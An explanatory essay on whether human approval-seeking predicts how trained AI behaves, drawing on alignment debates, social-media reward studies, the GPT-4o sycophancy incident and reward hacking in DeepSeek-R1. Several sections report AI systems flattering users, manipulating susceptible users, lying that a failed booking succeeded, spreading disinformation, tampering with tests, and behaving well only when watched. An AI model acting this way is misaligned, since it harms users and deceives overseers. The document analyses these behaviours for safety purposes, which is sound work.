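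## Whether human drives can predict trained AI

To predict anything about AI from the human cases, we have to decide what in them corresponds to the trainer, the reward and the trained model. Writers on AI have done this in two ways, and the history of prestige is a warning under one and fairly encouraging under the other.

### Evolution as the trainer, or the brain's own rewards

In the older comparison, evolution is the training process, fitness is the training objective, and a person is the trained model. The ancestral environment is the training environment, and the modern city is the deployment environment.

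The alternative is to compare training to a single lifetime. The brain's built-in rewards are the trainer, a person's experiences are the training data, and the adult's values are the result. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who prefers this version, compares the genome to the training code, which sets up the learning process. The connections between brain cells correspond to a model's weights, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned.

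Evolution acts on the genome, and a child inherits none of the skills or opinions its parents acquired. Pope therefore sees a modern person as a fresh copy of much the same learning system, trained from birth on different data, rather than as an ancient person placed in a modern environment. If a developer trained one model on medieval texts and another on recent ones, the models would behave differently, but the difference would not show how either copes with situations outside its training.

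If evolution is the trainer, the wish for prestige is at least a partial failure, because selection favoured people who left descendants, and people now pursue respect with great skill whether or not it leads to descendants. A developer should then worry about a model that competently pursues something other than what the training was for. The wish for prestige looks like a success if the trainer is instead the brain's built-in rewards. On Byrnes's account, the brain rewards approval, and people grow up wanting approval and finding it in settings their ancestors never saw. A developer who rewards a model for approval should then expect it to want approval and to be good at getting it.

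Developers choose a reward, as evolution did for humans, and then train a model on it, as experience trains a person over a lifetime. The comparison with evolution is more useful for asking whether the reward captures what developers intended, while the comparison with a lifetime is more useful for asking whether the model ends up wanting what they rewarded. New technology may misdirect even the human drive for social status. In the discussion under *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, Byrnes raises the possibility that people will become addicted to "sycophantic digital friends", whose approval would bring no status in the usual sense.

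*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* rejects the idea that people missed a target, on the grounds that fitness only measures how strongly selection acts. An observer 100,000 years ago could have correctly predicted that people would go on loving their children, feeling empathy and wanting revenge. This is a reasonable point about evolution, which had no intentions, but the function test still matters to developers because they do have intentions.

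### Ice cream, sucralose and contraception

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on the evolutionary comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, the argument begins with selection favouring people who ate energy-rich food, so people evolved a taste for sugar, fat and salt. Yet people often prefer ice cream to bear fat with honey and salt, even though the bear fat mixture contains more energy, and some deliberately consume the calorie-free sweetener sucralose. The book also uses contraception as an example. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an outside observer who knew only what selection had favoured could not have predicted these choices.

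Yudkowsky and Soares see the same uncertainty at three points in AI training. Developers may be wrong about what they are training a model to do. The model may develop motives that differ from what it was trained to do. It may also satisfy those motives in unexpected ways once it has more power. An AI that obeys people while it is weak might later invent "its own sucralose version of subservience". For a model that wanted approval, this could be a crowd of simulated admirers who are easier to please than people. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI with such strange aims would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

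These examples are surprising partly because the observer knows so little. An alien chemist who had studied the sweet receptor could have predicted that artificial sweeteners would work, but knowing only that our ancestors needed energy would not have been enough. AI developers know more than that about a model's training, but they have only imperfect ways to find out what motives it produced.

### A jar of bear fat

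In *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025), a blogger tested whether people would dislike the food that the aliens predicted. The blogger served rendered bear fat with honey and flaky salt to about ten people at Inkhaven, a gathering of bloggers. The forum version, *And it was surprisingly good*, gives ratings from the six who filled in a survey. Bear fat and ice cream both averaged 8.5 out of 10. Three people preferred ice cream, two preferred bear fat, and one rated them equally.

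The tasters had chosen to try the snack and may have enjoyed its novelty. They also compared a version made with expensive honey and salt to their memory of ordinary ice cream. The result is weak evidence of what most people prefer, but it shows that some people enjoy the food the aliens predicted.

Yudkowsky replied that shops don't sell it, and asked why nobody was trying to build a business on it if it was so good. Others pointed out that bears are much harder to farm than cattle. One commenter added that cream is easier to digest in quantity than pure fat, because its fat is dispersed in water.

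Knowing which nutrients people crave was enough to predict something they could enjoy, but predicting what they would mass-produce also required knowledge of farming and digestion. The blogger accepts that this leaves Yudkowsky's argument with some merit, because what a powerful AI would do matters, not only what it would like if someone offered it. A rough prediction such as "something sweet" may also miss the difference that matters most, since it covers both sugar and sucralose.

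### Descendants, breeding and upbringing

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review of the book, Hanson objects that its argument would also apply to our descendants, who will change through selection and culture in ways we can't foresee. If unpredictable change would make powerful AIs deadly, it should make powerful descendants deadly too. Some people reply that AI may change faster, or that its desires are easier to alter. Hanson answers that culture already makes human desires quite easy to alter, and he doubts that speed in clock time is what matters.

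A commenter on the review compares values to the design of an engine. Random changes to the blueprint will ruin the engine, but changes by competent people who want it to run may not. This is a good answer to Hanson, because people who care about their descendants can try to pass on what they value. But the commenter also concedes that deliberate shaping can work, which leaves a disagreement about how well developers can shape an AI.

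Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, suggests that animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because developers can deliberately shape training. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) would quite likely show both traits across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest friendly people kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might fail only at abilities far beyond those of people today. He regards this conclusion as tentative, and still sees a good chance that powerful AI will disempower humanity.

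Breeders also get traits they did not want, such as the breathing problems that came with the flat faces they selected in pugs. Similarly, natural selection gave tigers an orange coat that is conspicuous to people but hard for their prey to distinguish from green leaves. Training could likewise produce a model whose faults are invisible to its judges but obvious to someone with different information. Defenders of the comparison reply that developers have far more control than breeders because they can train on billions of examples. Developers do have more control, but they still have to know which examples to choose.

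Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that AI training resembles the way a person learns while growing up more than it resembles evolution. Their reason is that gradient descent, the usual training method, which makes many small changes to a network's weights to improve its score, can change every weight, whereas natural selection can affect what a brain learns only through the genome. They argue that if a child grows up in a culture that considers lending money at interest immoral, we can reliably predict that the child will come to agree.

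This is a good example of values following training, but it may depend on a reward that models lack. If Byrnes is right, children adopt such standards partly because their brains reward the approval of people they admire. A predictable upbringing can also instil a bad standard as easily as a good one, as it did in Chinese mothers who learned to admire bound feet.

Barnett and his co-authors also dispute the book's evidence that current AIs have alien motives. Yudkowsky and Soares cite models that used blackmail in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered their users. The critics answer that people do all these things, so a theory of "human drives" explains the evidence better than alien motives do. If so, human drives could help predict an AI's faults as well as its good behaviour.

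However, developers trained these models to imitate people, so human-like behaviour is weak evidence about their motives. Barnett and colleagues think this reasoning could make anyone look suspicious, including a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. They are right that the mere possibility of hidden malice is no reason to believe in it. But we know how coworkers usually behave when they have power over others, and we have far less experience of AIs with such power.

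Pope's other objection is that language models learn human concepts such as honesty during training, so developers can reward behaviour that draws on them. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not favour brains that rewarded people for caring about it. Developers who see a model doing something harmful can also stop rewarding it, whereas evolution had no chance to discourage a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed. Pope doesn't claim this is easy, because developers often use learned reward functions and don't know exactly what those functions reward.

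A model can understand honesty without being motivated by it. It also learns which answers its judges will mark as honest, and giving those answers usually earns at least as much reward as answering honestly, and more when the judges are mistaken. Christiano accepts this part of the pessimists' case. Because training data are imperfect, he expects training to favour models that predict the process behind their scores over models that acquire a general habit of being nice.

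### Following rules and being seen to follow them

Most reinforcement learning uses rewards that depend only on outward behaviour and its results, such as points in an Atari game. Byrnes calls these rewards "behaviorist". In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he argues that human social drives differ because the brain also uses a crude reading of its own thoughts to calculate reward.

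Byrnes gives an example in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*. Suppose you secretly press a reward button whenever you notice your robot following rules. He expects the robot to develop a desire to be noticed following rules, rather than the pride in following them that you might hope for. He also expects it to be ruthless and deceptive in pursuing that desire. Obeying or breaking a rule when you aren't looking makes no difference to the robot's reward, so a capable robot has a reason to learn when you are looking.

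People with Approval Reward can feel a little of that reward just by imagining what a friend would think, so keeping a promise can feel good even if nobody finds out. Byrnes allows that the effect may be small when someone is confident of getting away with breaking a rule, but he doesn't think it disappears.

He also uses Approval Reward to explain why people can welcome changes in their own values. An agent that wants to cure cancer normally has a reason to resist attempts to change that goal, because losing it would make a cure less likely. People, by contrast, tend to want desires that would impress their friends and idols. If those friends come to admire different things, a person may be glad to change as well.

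If Byrnes is right, a new social standard can change what people want to be like as well as how they behave in public. His robot would also learn the new standard, but only as a new way to get noticed.

A reward that depends on thoughts can still go wrong. People can imagine an audience that approves of whatever they do, and an AI might learn to produce thoughts that earn reward without becoming more trustworthy. Byrnes accepts that his pessimistic argument applies to at least some of these rewards.

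Whether an AI has anything like Approval Reward depends on how developers build it. Language models learn largely by imitating text written by people, most of whom want approval, so Byrnes is not surprised that the models sometimes behave as if they want it too. Some researchers find this reassuring, while others expect the behaviour to break down as models become more powerful. In December 2025, Byrnes took no position on that dispute and said he did not expect language models to lead to artificial general intelligence.

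He expects agents that learn by reinforcement without this imitation to have no Approval Reward unless programmers put it into the reward function, which nobody yet knows how to do. Researchers have not worked out all the details of the human version, and an AI would not grow up with a human body in a human society. Even a method that worked might put its developer at a competitive disadvantage.

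Developers train today's chatbots on human text and then with reinforcement learning. The text could give a model something like a human interest in approval, which reinforcement learning might then strengthen or weaken. For example, rewards that depended only on passing tests would do nothing to preserve that interest where it lowered the model's score.

### How an AI's judges differ from a person's

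Even if a model wanted approval much as people do, it would have different judges. A person usually has many judges, chooses some of them, and can lose a good reputation when they share what they have seen. During training, developers choose the model's judges, which may be paid raters, a reward model or an automatic check. These often assess only one answer at a time, without information about how the model behaved elsewhere. A frozen reward model also repeats its mistakes, so a trick that exploits one can keep earning reward.

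People often share the consequences of their judgements with the person they judge. If a community follows an incompetent hunter, everyone may go hungry, including the hunter. In AI training, by contrast, a rater who approves bad medical advice probably won't meet the patient, and the advice won't harm the reward model or the chatbot. Shared consequences give people a reason to notice mistakes, but foot-binding shows that this reason isn't always enough.

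A clever person can fool other people, but a model could become far more capable than all its judges. Christiano doubts that any reward function would remain safe if an arbitrarily intelligent AI optimized it as hard as possible. He is most optimistic about reward functions that become more capable as the model does. He also argues that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field, so the judges need not be as capable as the model. The ease of checking should help with errors that are obvious once pointed out, but it helps less with flattery, because a judge who enjoys an answer has little reason to look for its flaws.

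Developers can also correct a model more often than evolution can change an innate drive. Barnett and colleagues point out that OpenAI made its models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, observing problems and correcting those problems in later versions. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this will stop working once an AI is powerful enough to resist, so the methods developed on weaker models will have to work the first time on a stronger one. Their critics expect a long intermediate period in which AIs resemble Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. Hanson also thinks people may have a long time to reward and react to what AIs do.

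Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that there may be a critical first try but, unlike him, thinks developers can learn something useful beforehand. He worries that they may not act on what they learn, because they will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment.

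## Approval turned into a count: likes on social media and ratings of chatbots

Instagram users can like a photo, and ChatGPT users can rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Software counts the likes and ratings. The person who posted the photo learns from the count and adapts to it, as does the model if the developer uses the ratings in training.

A count of likes is closer to a socially defined target than the taste of sugar is, because people supply the count and can change their minds about what they like. But it is still a proxy, since a like shows only that somebody pressed a button, not why they did, whether they would still approve a month later, or what everyone else thought.

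### Likes and how often people post

A rat that gets food for pressing a lever presses more often when the food comes faster. Each press takes effort, but by waiting the rat misses food it could have earned, and it misses more when the rate of reward is higher. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, asked whether people time their posts the same way, with likes in place of food.

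In their model, each person keeps a running estimate of how much reward posting usually brings. After every post, the person compares the likes received with that estimate and with the effort of posting, and adjusts how long to wait before posting again. The researchers fitted the model to more than a million posts by 4,168 people. About half used Instagram, and the rest posted pictures on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening, where likes were less likely to bring money.

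For about 70 percent of the Instagram users, the model explained when they posted better than a simpler model in which each person posts at a steady rate regardless of likes. When a user's estimated reward rate was high, the gap between posts was about 18 percent, or roughly eight hours, shorter. On the forums, the difference ranged from 8 to 18 percent.

An exciting month might also lead people to post more and get more likes, so the researchers ran an experiment. They invited 176 people to post memes whenever they wanted during a 25-minute session. Each post received up to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, supposedly from other participants. People waited about 11 percent longer between posts when they received fewer likes.

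The timing of one group's posts, however, hardly depended on likes, and Instagram users with many followers seemed to get less out of each additional like. The study covers only when people post, so it leaves open whether likes change what they say.

### Likes and outrage

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings for the US Supreme Court, and the other half about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane. The researchers trained a classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognize moral outrage, meaning anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish.

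They then compared the likes and shares a user's outraged tweets received on one day with how much outrage the user expressed on the next. The analysis adjusted for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets received. When feedback for outrage doubled, for example from 5 to 10 likes and shares per tweet, users expressed 2 to 3 percent more outrage on their next day of tweeting.

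That is a small effect. Brady and colleagues point out that it could add up over time and across a network, or matter more for politicians, whose feedback can jump by far more than 100 percent. But the effect was weaker in people who had been tweeting for longer, so it would be a mistake to compound 2 percent a day into the future. These people may already have adjusted to their audience, in which case the daily figure understates how much likes had changed their behavior over the years.

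The researchers also ran two experiments with 120 participants each. Participants scrolled through a feed of 12 tweets, which were mostly outraged for one group and all neutral for the other. They then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and were told to earn as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, outrage earned more likes in both groups, and both groups chose it more often over the trials. In the second, whichever kind of tweet was more common in a group's feed earned more likes. People who earned more likes for neutral tweets learned to post neutral tweets.

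So the same learning can make people calmer or angrier, depending on what the audience rewards. On the real Twitter, outrage tends to attract more likes and shares. *Morality in the anthropocene*, a 2024 review, suggests a reason by comparing extreme moral content online to fast food. Both exaggerate something people evolved to notice, as the beer bottle does for the jewel beetle. If that is right, the people judging posts have a fixed response of their own, and a post can win their approval by triggering it.

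Tweets also give a poor picture of what people feel. Brady and colleagues measured only expressions of outrage, which can differ from the outrage people feel. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* used people's own reports of their feelings and found that the same person felt more outrage when using Twitter, by 0.19 of a standard deviation. But *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) found that readers saw more outrage in posts than the writers reported feeling, which led the readers to overestimate how hostile the group's norms were. A newcomer who reads the feed to learn what a group respects may therefore learn a standard that few of its members hold.

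### Adding a dislike button

Twitter, Instagram and TikTok show how many users liked a post, but not how many disliked it. *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression* (Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll, 2023) models how this omission affects someone who wants approval.

In the model, a person repeatedly posts opinions at one of five positions, from strongly for one policy (1) to strongly for its rival (5). The person has 50 contacts, ten at each position, who are more likely to like a post close to their own view and to dislike one far from it. Feedback F is

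F = 0.5 × likes − 0.5 × dislikes

with the second term set to zero if there is no dislike button. After posting at some position, the person updates its estimated value V:

new V = 0.5 × old V + 0.5 × F

Positions with a higher V then become more likely choices for the next post.

With the paper's settings, a moderate post can expect about 18 likes and an extreme one about 14. The moderate post's advantage is small because the total leaves out people who hate the extreme post. With a dislike button, the moderate post still gets about 15 more likes than dislikes, while the extreme one gets nearly as many dislikes as likes, so the gap between them grows from about 4 points to about 15. In the simulation, 40 percent of first posts were extreme. After 20 rounds, the share had fallen to 29 percent with likes alone and to 10 percent with both likes and dislikes.

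Konovalova and colleagues tested the prediction on 600 people, who chose among five options that all gave points with the same probabilities. Extreme options made up 27 percent of choices when participants saw only positive points and 13 percent when they saw both positive and negative points. This supports the learning part of the model, but participants were playing a game and had no opinions to defend.

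On a real platform, some people enjoy being hated by the other side. When the researchers made extreme posters treat dislikes as a reward, adding a dislike button made extreme posts more common. The button also does little if people are reluctant to press it, and survey answers suggest that many would be.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot ratings include a dislike button, but the user who presses it is the same person the answer was meant to please. This can encourage sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests.

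On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

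OpenAI trains its chatbots by reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

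Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 7 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 8. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and ratings 0.2, the honest answer wins by 6.4 to 5.6. At weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 6.2 to 5.8. The flattering answer takes the lead once the weight on ratings passes one third, so several small increases in that weight could have little effect on a model's behaviour before one more changes it noticeably.

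OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before release, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because OpenAI judged the model by thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model that had learned to collect approval would do well on those measures.

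OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on the role of the ratings. The earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes them as a normal part of how the company teaches its models, and blames the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. The later account describes the reward signal based on them as an addition. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the forum post *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, took this to be the first time OpenAI had used such a reward, and thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky. OpenAI considers the signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Neither account reports a training run with only this signal removed, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy it caused.

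OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let testers' concerns block a launch even when the metrics were good. This correction was faster than any in the history of sugar or foot-binding. It depended on people at the company who could decide that the score was a poor guide, because the model's training had no way to do so.

### Models that single out susceptible users

Researchers had already shown that ratings could teach a model worse behavior than flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in rounds. In each round, the model held many conversations with simulated users played by other language models, and the researchers then trained it on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down each conversation received.

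The model had been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the conversations. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and agreeing with extreme political views. In another setting, it had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users rated it badly for admitting the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. They couldn't see the failed attempt and gave their rating before they had any reason to find out.

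All the simulated users in these runs rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for something like therapy. In a more realistic version, only 2 percent of users did so, and the model learned to give harmful encouragement to that 2 percent and suitable advice to the others.

Such a small minority is enough because a model can get more approval by treating it differently. Suppose that out of 1,000 users, 20 give a thumbs-up to encouragement to relapse and 980 to good advice. Giving everyone good advice gets 980 thumbs-up, and encouraging everyone to relapse gets 20. A model that can tell the two groups apart gets all 1,000. With a smaller minority, tailoring the advice adds less reward, but it still adds some. In the main experiment, the model could identify the minority from background information that hinted at a gullible or dependent personality, though the effect also appeared without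 that hint.

This kind of targeting is hard to detect. The trained models often scored about the same as before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, with no difference at all when 2 percent of users were susceptible. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the test scores but hardly changed the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations.

Using a second language model to screen the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data worked somewhat better. In the therapy and political conversations, the screening caught much of the bad behaviour, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. In the booking task, the model stopped lying and instead tried to talk people out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The screening model was less likely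 to detect this tactic than lies.

Williams and colleagues chose how the simulated users would behave, so the experiments don't measure how many real people reward harmful advice. They show that a model can learn in training to identify such people and treat them differently, without anyone intending it. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour from the ratings. Paid raters are somewhat safer in this respect, because the model usually has no information about who will rate it and so can't tailor its answers to that person's weaknesses.

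### Training to win an audience

A company that uses AI to write advertisements will care more about sales than ratings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and posts from news articles. An audience of 20 characters played by a language model compared two versions of each item and chose one.

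In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions. A separate model then checked the messages for false or harmful content.

The abstract's sales and election figures combine a gain from one training run with a harm from another. In the table below, the gain and the harm come from the same run, which used text feedback. A gain of 5 percentage points means the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's in 55 percent of comparisons.

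| Task | Model | Gain with audience (percentage points) | Misrepresentation or disinformation, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |

Populist rhetoric also rose in the election task, from 23.0 to 25.0 percent of Llama's statements and from 26.7 to 29.9 percent of Qwen's. The researchers had told the models to stay truthful, but in one sales example the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. In a social media example, it changed the reported death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

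Some of these changes are tiny. In the sales task, Llama made only about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Success and dishonesty also did not always rise together. Qwen misrepresented products more often but barely gained any customers, and Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. Still, the other nine of the ten measures of harmful content, five for each model, rose after training. Training models to compete for an audience therefore risks making them less honest, though it doesn't always do so.

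The gains carried over to real people in the one case El and Zou checked. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent.

### What flattering answers do to people

ChatGPT users often notice flattery and dislike it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which analysed discussions among users, reports that many found it irritating, partly because compliments at the start of an answer waste time. They worried more about unconditional agreement, which had led some to make bad home repairs or had made their health anxiety worse. About 1.4 percent of the discussion concerned something like addiction to the chatbot's validation.

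People seem less able to resist agreement when it is about their own quarrels. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models told users that they had acted well. In response to requests for advice, the models did so 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

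These models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, which newer models have since replaced, so the figures are weak evidence of how sycophantic the leading models were by late 2026.

The effect on users probably depends less on the particular model. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not. After eight exchanges, those with the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments with imaginary conflicts. Neither the tone of the answers, warm or neutral, nor telling people that the advice came from a human made a significant difference. Participants also rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the sycophantic chatbot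 more and were more willing to use it again.

One conversation is a short test, and what people say about apologizing may not match what they do. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes five experiments with 3,075 people in total, including one that followed users for three weeks. Conversations with a sycophantic chatbot kept making people feel good at the time, but did not bring the later benefits that support from other people usually does, such as feeling more connected to friends and family. They also changed how participants approached those relationships.

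A model that has learned to please its users can do badly on the welfare test even when they are satisfied. It also fails the function test if the developer wanted good advice, but it easily passes the target test if the target was a high rating.

### Reasons, reputation and other people's views

A count of approvals leaves out the reasons people could give if asked. El and Zou tried to restore those reasons with text feedback, but it didn't make the models more honest overall. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose to 4.0 percent when the model learned only from the audience's choices, and to 4.8 percent when it also learned their reasons. For Llama, the figures were 6.6 and 5.5 percent, so the reasons helped in that task, but they made no difference to its disinformation in the election task.

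A likely explanation is that the audience saw only the messages. A customer can explain that soft silicone sounds comfortable without knowing whether the case contains any. Reasons are more useful when the judge knows something the score misses, as OpenAI's expert testers did when they felt the new model was slightly off.

People also often give likes and ratings before they see the consequences of what they are rating. A travel agent who lies about a booking may get a warm thank-you, then an angry call from the customer at the airport and a bad reputation. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, conversations lasted one or two turns and included no such later consequences. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help with mistakes that users eventually discover.

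Asking users to rate a chatbot again after a month may not help much with flattery. People in the three-week study went on enjoying the sycophantic chatbot, and those in the live conversations wanted to come back to it. Neither group would necessarily have noticed any harm, since someone who never apologizes may never learn that an apology would have saved the friendship. Users who noticed no harm would give the same thumbs-up a month later. The developer would need evidence about outcomes, such as whether the traveller got on the plane or the friends are still speaking.

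The friend on the other side of the quarrel can't rate the chatbot's answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the same research, reports that sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. This finding was exploratory, but it could explain why users became less willing to make up.

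Members of the Reddit forum, like chatbots, hear only the poster's version, yet they often conclude that the poster was wrong. This suggests that one-sided information only partly explains why chatbots flatter users. Forum members can also win votes, but mainly from other readers, whereas a chatbot is rated by the person who wants to be right. Having bystanders rate the chatbot should therefore make flattery less rewarding. But it would also reward the chatbot for pleasing bystanders, and on Twitter bystanders rewarded outrage.

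## Automatic checks: training on tests and known answers

Developers who distrust people's ratings can sometimes train a model without them. A program can check the model's answer to a maths problem against the known answer, or run its code on test cases. A flattering tone doesn't raise the score, and the same answer always gets the same score, so automatic checks are the closest thing in AI training to the sweet receptor.

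### How a model learns from a check

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model this way. They skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions, and went straight to reinforcement learning. The model, called R1-Zero, learned as follows:

1. The model receives a problem in mathematics, coding or logic and writes 16 separate attempts, each with its reasoning followed by an answer.
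2. A program scores each attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in coding it runs the submitted program on prepared test cases. An attempt also earns credit for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places.
3. The training algorithm compares each attempt's score with those of the other attempts at the same problem.
4. It adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, with limits on how far the model can move at once.
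5. The process repeats with new problems, 32 at a time, for 10,400 steps.

The comparison in the third step uses the formula

advantage = (score − average score of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 scores

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, ignoring credit for format. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success is reinforced much more strongly. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the attempts score the same, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

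During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, well above the average score of human competitors. The reward depended only on the answer and its format, yet the model began to write longer reasoning, check its own work and try other approaches. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning.

### What DeepSeek gained and lost by using rules

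Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek decided against training a reward model to judge the attempts at reasoning tasks because they had found that reward models are prone to reward hacking when training runs for a long time. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process.

The rules also had a drawback. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in the same piece of reasoning, which made it hard to read but didn't lower its score. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. This was another fixed proxy, and it made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

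R1-Zero was also much weaker at everyday requests than at mathematics. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which an AI judge compares answers to general requests, it scored 24.7, while R1 scored 87.6. R1's competition score was only slightly higher than R1-Zero's, at 79.8 against 77.9. R1 had learned from written examples as well as from further reinforcement, but much of the AlpacaEval gain came in the last stage of training, which included reward models for helpfulness and safety and raised the score from 62.1 to 87.6.

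This is good evidence that DeepSeek's rules left out a lot of what users want, though an AI judge's preferences are only a proxy for what users want. Guo and colleagues used the reward models for only the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. They name writing as a task for which it is hard to build a reliable check.

### A check that almost matches its goal

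Comparing final answers is an imperfect check even in mathematics, because a faulty argument can reach the right number. Proof checkers examine the argument itself. In a language such as Lean, a mathematician or a model writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A program then checks that each step follows from the axioms or earlier results. A false theorem cannot pass unless the program has a bug or the axioms are contradictory. Nobody has to read the proof, however long, or trust the model's account of it.

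The link between a valid proof and a true theorem doesn't depend on circumstances, unlike the link between sweetness and useful energy. A proof checker's fixed rules therefore work as well on new theorems as on familiar ones. It seems that a fixed signal can generalize extremely well if logic connects it to the goal, rather than a pattern that holds in only one environment.

Even so, a proof checker cannot verify whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, or whether anyone will learn from the proof. It accepts both a short, clear proof of a theorem and a correct one a hundred times as long, but a mathematician who wants to understand the result will much prefer the short one.

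### Passing the tests without doing the task

Software tests are further from their goal. They run a program on a limited number of inputs, so a program can pass them all and still fail on the next one. It can also pass because it contains the expected answers, or because the model has tampered with the tests. All of these programs earn full reward, since the formula above doesn't depend on how an attempt got its score. If 15 honest attempts at a hard problem fail and one passes by a trick, that one gets the advantage of 3.87.

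This can happen only if the model tries the trick during training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports failed first attempts to produce cheating by reinforcement learning on two fairly strong coding models from the Qwen 3 family. In a different setup, another Qwen model could replace the function that tested its code, and it learned to cheat within about 100 steps in every run the researchers observed. So a loophole doesn't always lead to cheating, but a model that finds one can quickly learn to use it.

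R1-Zero provides some evidence that training on checks encourages cheating. In later tests on the same tasks, it cheated much more often than DeepSeek-V3, which was built on the same base model. Their training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the checks.

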